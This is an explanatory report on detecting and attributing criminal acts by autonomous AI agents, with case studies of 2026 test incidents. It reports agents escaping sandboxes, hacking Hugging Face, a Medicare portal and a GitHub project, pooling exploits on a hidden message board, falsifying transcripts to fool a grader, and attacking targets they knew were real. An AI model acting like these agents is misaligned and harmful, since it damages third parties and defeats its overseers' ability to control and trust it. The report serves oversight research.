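# Monitoring autonomous AI agents for criminal activity: detection, attribution and the limits of oversight

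## What it takes to watch an AI agent for crime

Monitoring AI agents for criminal activity means observing what they do on real computer systems, recognising acts that criminal law forbids, and tracing those acts to a person or organisation that can be held responsible. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and chooses its own steps towards a goal. For example, a chatbot can tell its user when flights leave, while an agent built on the same model can open the airline's website, compare fares, fill in the form and pay.

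*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more directly it acts in the world, the longer the horizon of its goals, and the less a person specifies how to reach them. By that standard, a language model alone is not an agent. It becomes part of one when somebody builds a program around it, called scaffolding, that supplies instructions, memory and access to tools. An agent running with no person in the loop can take several consequential steps before anybody notices. It can also start other agents to do parts of its work, and Chan and colleagues knew of no way to detect this.

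For years, AI crime was mostly theoretical. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (King, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019), a literature survey, based its case that AI might take part in crime on two experiments. In one, researchers used machine learning to tailor phishing messages to each recipient; in the other, simulated trading agents learned to manipulate a market with false orders. By autumn 2026 there were real incidents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) lists several cases in which agents from the leading developers OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to other organisations' systems.

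### The act and the mental element

Most serious crimes require both an act or failure to act that the law forbids (*actus reus*) and a mental element (*mens rea*), which is the intention, knowledge or recklessness that must accompany it. A traveller who takes a stranger's suitcase off the carousel, believing it is hers, has taken another person's property but has not stolen it. When software performs the act, King and colleagues look for the mental element in a human, who may have intended the offence or known that deploying the software could lead to one. How far the law can extend this approach is disputed.

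The division matters for monitoring because one organisation seldom holds evidence of both the act and the mental element. The act leaves traces on the system where it happened, such as a login, a copied file or a payment. Evidence of the mental element lies with the people behind the agent, in what they asked it to do, what permissions they gave it and what they knew of its past behaviour.

Much of what alarms people about agents is not a crime. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) distinguishes deviant, unlawful and criminal behaviour. Deviant behaviour departs from technical, social or ethical expectations without breaking a formal rule, as when two agents distort prices in an online marketplace by means that no law expressly forbids. Unlawful behaviour breaks a codified rule, such as a contract or a privacy regulation. Criminal behaviour is the narrower class that criminal law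 prohibits and punishes, including fraud and unauthorised intrusion into computer systems. A monitor that looks for departures from instructions will therefore flag many acts that could not be prosecuted.

### What each party can see

The developer, the company that trains the model, knows the most about the model's general tendencies from test results, training methods and earlier incidents. The developer sees individual sessions only if it also hosts the model. Once it publishes the parameters of an open-weight model, anyone with the hardware can run the model privately, and the developer can't see those sessions.

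The model provider has the fullest view of a session. This is the company that hosts the model for customers, often its developer, and Chan and colleagues call it the deployer. Because the model runs on its machines, the provider can read the user's instructions, the model's written reasoning, every command to a tool and every result that comes back. It also holds the account records that connect a session to a customer. It cannot see whether the customer had permission for the agent to probe a server, or what happened on that server afterwards. If a user combines models from several providers, each provider sees only part of the activity. Some business customers also get access with no logging of inputs or outputs, subject to automatic checks for abuse, and in some cases they can turn off the safety filters. When Chan and colleagues wrote, Google's no-logging terms still allowed it to keep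 logs for 72 hours.

The operator, the person or organisation that sets the agent to work, knows the purpose of the job and its limits, so the operator is the main source of evidence on the mental element and also a likely suspect. An honest operator may not be watching, as happened in July 2026 when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran agents on a hacking exercise with no monitor on the exercise itself. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), general network monitoring alerted its security team on the morning of 28 July to data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended all the runs within an hour, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July.

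The receiving system is the website, server or service on which the agent acts. Its owners see the requests that arrive and the damage they do, but not the instructions or reasoning behind them, and they may not know that the visitor is a machine. One of AISI's agents submitted malicious code to a public project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer could judge the code and refused it, but GitHub learned what the agents had been doing from AISI, which had the transcripts. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was in a similar position that month when it disclosed an intrusion by agents. OpenAI confirmed only later that the agents had come from one of its own tests, according to Help Net Security.

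Regulators and police see the least, because they cannot observe the traffic themselves and depend on what the others report or hand over. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) therefore urges governments to support standards under which agents carry identifiers that point to an accountable developer, and to work with developers to study how agents behave. For agents that run without a model provider, Chan and colleagues look to the companies that rent out computing hardware. Those companies can notice a very large deployment by the resources it consumes, but they would miss a single agent running on somebody's own machine.

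### Identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs

Chan and colleagues propose three kinds of measures to fill these gaps, as options for further study rather than immediate adoption.

An agent identifier is a credential or signed label that an agent uses to show a receiving system what it is and who is responsible for it. Its form depends on the output. An image might carry a watermark, while a request to another company's server might carry an extra header. Designers have to decide which outputs carry the identifier, who may read it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only indicates that an agent is involved. They can attach an "agent card" that lists details such as the agent's goals and permissions, the results of safety tests on the underlying model, and the user and developers behind the agent. A regulator who heard of an agent running financial scams could then match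 the identifier on its transactions to the card and ask the model provider to investigate or shut the agent down.

All this depends on the agent presenting its label. An agent can instead bypass the interface meant for software and use a website as a person would. Chan and colleagues suggest that receiving systems could withhold services from agents without identifiers, or require proof of human identity for high-risk actions. They concede that an agent might forge identity documents or steal real ones.

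Real-time monitoring is the automated analysis of an agent's activity as it happens, so that the model provider or the receiving system can flag an action and perhaps block it. It does not require stored records, so providers can offer it even to customers who have paid for no logging. Chan and colleagues compare it to a moderation filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message without keeping a record of the chat. The monitor can only catch what is recognisable in the moment. It suits clear rules, such as a ban on certain tools, a cap on usage or a block on leaking sensitive data, and it can pick out anomalies. When it flags a large transaction, the provider might pause the agent until the user confirms, much as a bank freezes a card. After its July incident, AISI suspended its riskiest cyber tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous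 capabilities* (2026), resumed most of its testing around 1 October with real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access.

Activity logs are stored records of an agent's inputs and outputs. They range from a summary to a complete transcript that includes the written reasoning and every use of a tool. Investigators use them mainly after the event, to connect what the agent did to what a particular user chose. The model provider's log shows how a tool fitted into the agent's overall activity, and the receiving system's log adds what the agent did to the tool. Deciding how long to keep logs is difficult because harm may surface long after a session ends, and because a user can start a new agent with the old one's memory, so that investigators have to join several logs to follow one course of conduct.

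*Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that agents are easier to investigate than people in one respect, because developers can build them to record their own activities automatically and in detail, which no human employee does. But a transcript is weaker evidence of purpose than it looks. AISI replayed the July incident with Mythos 5, the Anthropic model responsible for most of it, and edited the model's notes to say clearly that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the model either agreed that an attack would be harmful and attacked anyway, or justified the attack by falsely concluding that the target was simulated. An investigator who believed this justification would conclude that the agent had made an honest mistake. But the model attacked just as often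 after AISI's edits, which suggests that it was not simply mistaken about the target.

Each of the three measures reduces privacy. If people delegate shopping, correspondence and banking to agents, a log of the agent's activity is in effect a log of the person's, and the provider is a convenient place for a government to look for information about that person. Chan and colleagues propose collecting data in proportion to the risk of the activity, and releasing identifiable records only if there is a compelling need or an independent adjudicator approves. They add that visibility alone is not enough, because people who can see a harm may have no power to stop it.

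### Attribution, feasibility and acts across systems

King and colleagues named three problems that any scheme of this sort faces. They wrote before language-model agents existed, and their examples come from social media bots, trading programs and smuggling, but the problems apply to language-model agents with little change.

Attribution means linking an act to the agent that did it, and the agent to the account or organisation behind it. Both links are harder to establish when an agent operates independently of its user. King and colleagues illustrate this with drug-smuggling submarines. Between 2000 and 2016, prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, won more than 500 criminal cases against smugglers who used crewed submarines. An uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard to arrest, and intercepting it won't lead investigators to the smugglers unless its hardware or software holds some trace of who obtained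 it. Manufacturers can plant such traces, and software companies can watermark what their products generate, but these measures help only where somebody controls who makes the components. Attribution must ultimately reach a human being. Floridi (2019), in *Asking "Whodunnit?" in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that legal responsibility must stay with those who design, develop and deploy the technology, because the idea of holding a program to account is far-fetched.

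The feasibility of monitoring depends on speed, complexity and money. Deploying a bot is far cheaper than paying a person to examine it, so attackers can deploy more bots than human reviewers can check. Automated detectors help reviewers keep up, but they are trained and tested on bots that have already been caught, a sample that may leave out the more evasive ones. A claimed detection rate may therefore apply only to bots that are easier to catch. King and colleagues suggest using knowledge of a particular field, such as the institutional signs of financial fraud, instead of generic patterns that an offender can learn to avoid.

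Some crimes are spread across several systems and look innocent on each one. A program might praise an obscure share on social media and then sell it on an exchange at the inflated price, leaving neither company with a record of both steps. In experiments with copied profiles, an identity cloned from one social network to another deceived more users than a clone on the same network, where users could compare it with the original. AISI's agents worked across GitHub, a file-transfer service and Tor, and one of them left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. The remedy in the literature is a loop in which one system passes relevant activity to another, which assesses it and reports back. This would require companies with separate customers and separate privacy duties to share data continuously, and King and colleagues present it as a conceptual proposal with no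 working example.

### Why most alarms can be false

When crime is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it has access to all the relevant data. Suppose a model provider hosts 1,000,000 agent sessions, of which 100 contain an offence. Its monitor catches 95% of the offences and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 sessions, so it raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 95 out of 10,094, or about 0.9%. Reviewers would open roughly 105 innocent sessions for every offence they found. At five minutes a session, one person would need about 840 hours to review all the flagged sessions.

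In general, if a share *p* of sessions contains an offence, and the monitor catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

precision = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is very small, false alarms far outnumber correct ones. Catching every offence would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half the alarms to be correct, the provider would have to cut wrongful flags from 1 in 100 innocent sessions to about 1 in 10,500.

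*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this argument to a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion record but also flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, about 98% would be false. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to so many false alarms, but studies of power stations and other industrial plants suggested to him that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

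AISI's July exercise is an example of a high base rate. AISI found that an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8.2%. At that rate, the same hypothetical monitor would have a precision of about 89%, without any improvement to the software.

| Share of sessions with an offence | True alarms per million | False alarms per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
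| 0.01% (the example above) | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 8.2% (the rate in AISI's runs) | 77,869 | 9,180 | 89% |

So a monitor that performs well on test runs like these could be nearly useless on ordinary traffic. There are good reasons not to read the 8.2% as a crime rate. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete within its intended scope. The figure also counts actions outside the terms of a test, which are deviance in Campedelli's sense. Some of them, such as the attempt to plant malicious code, might fall under computer-misuse law, but no court has considered them.

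The figure also averages over very different models. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 in a single run by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At least one such action occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs, and none of the 44 runs by five other models. Most of the 19 belonged to one sustained line of activity, so they are not independent events. Help Net Security reports that in later simulated tests, again with the classifiers off, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The rate also depends on where counting starts. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for replays from a chosen point in the July transcript, in which Mythos 5 began the attack on the GitHub project 83% of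 the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

There is no comparable number for ordinary use. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing and cannot yet estimate how likely it is in other settings. A provider that installs a monitor today therefore cannot know in advance which row of the table applies, and can learn the monitor's precision only by checking its alarms.

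## The Hugging Face intrusion: who noticed, and when

In July 2026, Hugging Face noticed within about two days that AI agents had broken into its servers. OpenAI took another week to find out that the agents were its own. OpenAI had trained the models, hosted them and set them to work, so it had the agents' transcripts and instructions, while Hugging Face had only the traces they left on machines it could inspect.

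The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must write a working attack on software with a known weakness and prove its success by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI explained in its technical report, published on 26 August, that it ran the test in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access, and switched off its cyber classifiers. Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers. They could all reach Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. Agents found weaknesses in this server and used it to get onto the internet. They also used it to leave messages for one another, which OpenAI had not intended.

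Many of the agents faced tasks that may have been impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI found that the longer it let them work, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join the message board.

The main dates come from OpenAI's report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published on 16 July.

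| Date in 2026 | Event | Who held the evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through Artifactory | An OpenAI team saw some of it | None reported |
| 27 June | A security tool at OpenAI flags agents scanning the network | OpenAI's responders, who traced it to ExploitGym | Staff let the test run on |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of Artifactory | OpenAI's responders, who found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July |
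| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face had security logs, OpenAI had transcripts | Hugging Face shut the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Hugging Face knew the actions but not the model | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI | Responders began stopping the test five and a half hours later |
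| 20 July | The companies compare stolen credentials | Both | They recognised a single event |

### The warnings inside OpenAI

On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that needed files in Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried and failed to get online through Artifactory, leaving a file on the server. Four days later another agent, missing a database file, wrote a note there asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given all of them the same Artifactory login, so posting a note required no hacking.

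By 26 May, agents had found a way through Artifactory to the open internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team did, and admits only that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. On 26 May, agents also used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public to set up a relay on Hugging Face's platform. Hugging Face therefore had traces of OpenAI's agents on its systems nearly two months before it learned whose they were. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion.

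The unanswered warning in May had consequences beyond the runs in which it arose. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, reports that OpenAI began training the highly persistent model on 11 June, with access to Artifactory and to the messages that earlier models had left there. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind this model, it found that the model had probed its surroundings more and more often as training went on, and had sometimes earned a reward by doing so.

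The alarm of 27 June was more specific. A security tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network for open connections, a day after agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. But the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. A likely one is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, so the staff expected alerts about hacking. But the target should have mattered, because the agents were attacking OpenAI's own server instead of the software in their task.

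The agents' activity then overloaded Artifactory, which failed late on 4 July. The alert on 5 July led responders to an administrator account that agents had created and to add-ons that let the agents run commands on the server. The responders took the server offline, revoked the credentials and rebuilt the server, and on 6 July they reported the weakness to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server, and by that evening they had a new message board.

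The response on 5 and 6 July repaired a server but did not address what the agents were doing. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not then know of the message board, or did not see its significance. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but that evidence had not reached the people who could have connected the two alarms.

### Hugging Face reconstructs the attack

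On 10 July, an agent found working logins for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. OpenAI counts 14 logins, while the outside investigators mention only two. Early on Saturday 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal its passwords and keys. Shortly after 16:00 UTC, an agent first ran its own commands on one of these servers. In under 13 hours, agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of servers. They eventually ran code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers and copied four private code repositories.

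Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an automated system that uses a language model to separate security signals from everyday noise. The system flagged the compromise only when it correlated several signals. In its disclosure, dated Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face placed the detection "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July, the day it shut the agents out. The company also promised that serious alerts would from then on reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that its alerting had been slower at weekends, though the company does not say so.

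Hugging Face then had to reconstruct what the agents had done. They had attacked through a program they had taken over, which a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, rather than directly from OpenAI's network. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later account of the reconstruction. While fighting off the intrusion, the company recovered some of the agents' logs from this outside machine. It matched the entries to commands, then compared these with its own platform's records. The agents had encrypted much of the material and split it into pieces, and Hugging Face used a language model to decipher most of it. The resulting record contains about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

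Hugging Face's chronology starts two days before the date OpenAI gives for the break-in. Daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* help explain the difference. Of the 17,613 actions, 4,914 took place on 9 and 10 July, when the agents were preparing the attack and looking for a way in, and 7,677 took place on 11 July alone. Hugging Face includes the preparations it found in the recovered logs, while OpenAI dates the compromise from the first successful entry. Without those logs, Hugging Face would have known much less about the first two days.

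Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face's account, reports that most of the agents' actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the account, pointed out that whenever an agent sent the cloud system a destructive command, it asked only for a simulation. This may be evidence that the agents were not trying to cause damage, but their own transcripts show that they did not have permission to be there. One agent wrote that its user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra".

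Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, which meant sending them large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safety filters blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. With the model's help, Hugging Face completed the analysis in hours, when it said such work would usually take days.

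The company advised other organisations to install and test a capable model before they need one, but it did not conclude that providers should drop their filters. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives similar advice, warning security teams not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. Open-weight models are hard to oversee because they run independently of any provider, but that independence let the victim investigate an attack that the hosted models would not analyse.

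Even so, Hugging Face could tell little from its evidence about who was behind the attack. On 16 July, the company did not know whether the agents ran on a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or on an open-weight model. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement but could not name a suspect.

### How the two investigations met

After the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI dates this contact to 17 July, but Willison dates it to 16 July. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the news with its own tests, although responders had dealt with hacking by ExploitGym agents less than two weeks earlier.

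OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face intrusion after an alarm about other activity. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a security tool reported unusual requests involving Artifactory's access rights. Agents running on a different unreleased model had found keys left over from the earlier activity and were breaking into OpenAI's cloud systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. By then the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI treats this activity as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone that day, the company might have taken longer to discover its part in the intrusion.

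On 20 July, responders examined an account at a third company, which OpenAI does not name, where the agents had been storing files. The files included Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them, it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked two because the intruder had taken them. Hugging Face said its own investigation had also found the storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI announced its responsibility the next day and stopped all training and use of the persistent model on 25 July.

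Attribution thus depended on details that appeared in both companies' records. OpenAI could have searched its transcripts for the name Hugging Face, but until 19 July it had no particular reason to look. Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence by 20 July at the latest, but neither company has said when Hugging Face found it. If Hugging Face found the name before OpenAI's first call, a more specific conversation could have settled the attribution three days earlier.

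OpenAI is now extending its automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which had focused on its internal coding agents, to training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning act, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. No such rule applied on 27 June, so the staff on duty did not need a reason to let the test continue.

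According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI ran its reviews after the intrusion, when it knew what to look for, and it has not said how many false alarms the system produces in ordinary research. If most alarms are false, the rule will interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

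### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

Three outside researchers studied the agents during six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and described the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three researchers had a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

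OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the persistent research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face could not have told from its own evidence how many agents took part, and its account of the attack refers throughout to "the agent". From what the agents did on its systems, Hugging Face concluded that they wanted to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that many had already worked out how to produce the flag without solving their task, but wrongly assumed that an automated grader would check how they had obtained it. About 60%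 of the 100 mainly wanted to find out how this grader worked, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. The two aims overlap, and the researchers had no time to check the classification closely. Still, the difference shows that much of the purpose behind an attack can be missing from the victim's logs.

None of the agents reported the attack to a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting somebody to hacking or cheating, but none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. An operator who wants agents to report one another would at least have to give them a way to do so.

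The choice of transcripts affected what the researchers could find. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and later some 200 more, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers took random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them, most of those agents were missing from the sample. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger scale and estimated that the sample covered about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied a much larger set, made up of every ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the board. This time the researchers could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. They learned only on this visit that some agents had succeeded in falsifying records, so their report would have missed this if they had stopped after the two days originally planned.

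### Falsified records and the value of a transcript

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contain entries that misstate which command an agent ran or what result it got. The count is a minimum because the automated search missed cases that the researchers knew about. Almost all of the transcripts come from agents that had used the message board, where the methods of falsification circulated, so the 7% is not a rate for the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face or the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. The rate among agents that never found the board is unknown.

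All the falsifications Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests. The agents wanted to deceive a grader that they imagined but that OpenAI had not set up, and their reasoning seldom mentioned deceiving people. Wijk and colleagues accept that a very skilful falsification might leave no trace, but they would then expect to have seen some middling attempts too, and they saw none.

OpenAI gives a more reassuring account of this, stating that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's monitors use a separate record, or if OpenAI was referring to different attempts. Neither report settles the point, and the researchers could not raise it because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

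A transcript is therefore closer to testimony than to a recording, because an entry may show what the machine reported to the agent rather than what the machine did. A suspicious transcript can still be strong evidence, since the agents here had no apparent reason to invent crimes, but an innocent-looking one is weaker evidence that nothing happened. The written reasoning was more reliable, in that the researchers searched for agents manipulating their own reasoning to mislead the grader and found none. However, AISI's replays of its own July incident show that even unaltered reasoning can give a false account of why an agent acted.

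Even truthful transcripts had gaps. Some of the agents' working environments reset during the tests and erased recent activity, which the researchers estimated at 3 to 4% of the total. Other transcripts broke off early. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the researchers estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. This would be a serious weakness for a prosecutor who needed to show that a particular agent sent a particular command at a given minute.

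Logs from the receiving system can fill some of these gaps, but they can't be fully trusted. The agents had administrator rights on some of Hugging Face's machines and full control of the outside machine from which Hugging Face recovered the agents' logs. Hugging Face also had to separate real effects from decoy activity. Its reconstruction is convincing mainly because it compared the recovered logs with separate platform records. Likewise, the link between the two companies is convincing mainly because each independently found the same credentials, account and server name.

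### Can an invited investigator be independent?

OpenAI decided whether METR and Redwood could investigate, and on what terms. It limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events of May and the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July. The parties agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The investigation did not cover whether the safeguards worked, how far the compromise extended or how well OpenAI conducted its own investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. It commented on the drafts, and the researchers changed structure, emphasis and tone in response.

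METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis, and it depends on good relations with the companies it studies. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and say this concern influenced some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell which decisions were affected.

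The researchers reply that they still stand by their findings. They state at the top of their report that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered their questions, and invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. An outsider without the company's cooperation would have had none of this material. The researchers also published evidence of falsified records that OpenAI's own report plays down, which counts in their favour. They consider the exercise an excellent precedent.

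These replies answer the charge that the investigators merely repeated what OpenAI told them, but not the objection that the company under investigation chose the questions. METR had earlier said that an investigation of this kind should cover, among other things, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how it had arisen in training, but the agreement with OpenAI left out both.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the researchers relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI's safety filters hindered the work at first, much as other providers' filters had done at Hugging Face, until OpenAI switched them off for the team. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, with errors that the researchers sometimes caught only late. One agent overlooked a large amount of data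 for a draft chart. Another described how an attacking agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless-sounding label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers noticed no outright lies but could not rule them out. They suspected that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

Using a different developer's model would have reduced this risk, though OpenAI might have hesitated to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that objection, as it did for Hugging Face, but might have been less capable. As a safeguard, the researchers checked samples by hand, but they say they still had to take much of the analysis on trust.

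The investigation's limited scope matters most for the question of who noticed the agents and when. Wijk and colleagues provide good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but they had no mandate to ask why staff let the test continue on 27 June, or who knew about the message board before OpenAI restarted its tests. CrowdStrike, a security company, checked key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers. The public account of the missed alarms therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which missed them, and will continue to unless the lawsuit and official inquiries that followed make the internal records public.

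## The Medicare portal and the false police tip: acts found months later

Hugging Face noticed the agents that broke into its servers, though it could not tell whose they were. In two other cases from the summer of 2026, the affected organisations noticed nothing. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website on 18 June, and a model from Anthropic's Claude family sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness statement on 18 July. Each developer found the incident by searching stored transcripts of its own tests, and told the affected organisation almost three months after it happened.

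### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its Medicare Statistics Reporting Service website publishes aggregate figures on Medicare and pharmaceuticals. The site is separate from the systems that hold individual claims and payments, according to Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent had been given the task of researching medical spending and was running inside OpenAI without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on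 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States).

Members of the public query the portal through a reporting interface. The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through that interface, so it needed no account or password. OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file that it then read back. The test file would have confirmed that the agent could write to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access.

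The task, as OpenAI and the government have described it, did not call for hacking. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had met obstacles and "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". If a person had deliberately done the same, prosecutors might treat it as unauthorised access to a computer. The government is considering whether the act broke Australian law, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

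Services Australia's systems seem to have logged the break-in without flagging it. Its security team reviewed the logs in September to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported, but Information Age's timeline shows no alarm at the agency before OpenAI's email. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email. It may have gone unnoticed partly because the requests came through a public interface and the agent left the statistics intact.

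### An email to a public inbox

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of what the company calls "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, Australian time, about 83 days after the act.

OpenAI sent the email to an agency address for security tips from the public. Staff found it 35 hours later in a daily sweep of the inbox. They began checking the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the weakness the next day, with help from penetration testers, specialists who attack systems with the owner's permission. They rated the impact as low and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. By then, 88 days had passed since the agent used the weakness, and anyone else who found it in that time could have used it too. OpenAI had known about it for at least the last 34 of those days.

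The documents also suggest that the victim relied on the developer's word. A briefing for ministers on 18 September said there was no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials, and no evidence of ongoing access. This closely matched the assurance in OpenAI's email, which the agency's security team was still checking against its logs that day. The prime minister's office heard of the incident on 19 September, and Albanese spoke about it publicly on 24 September.

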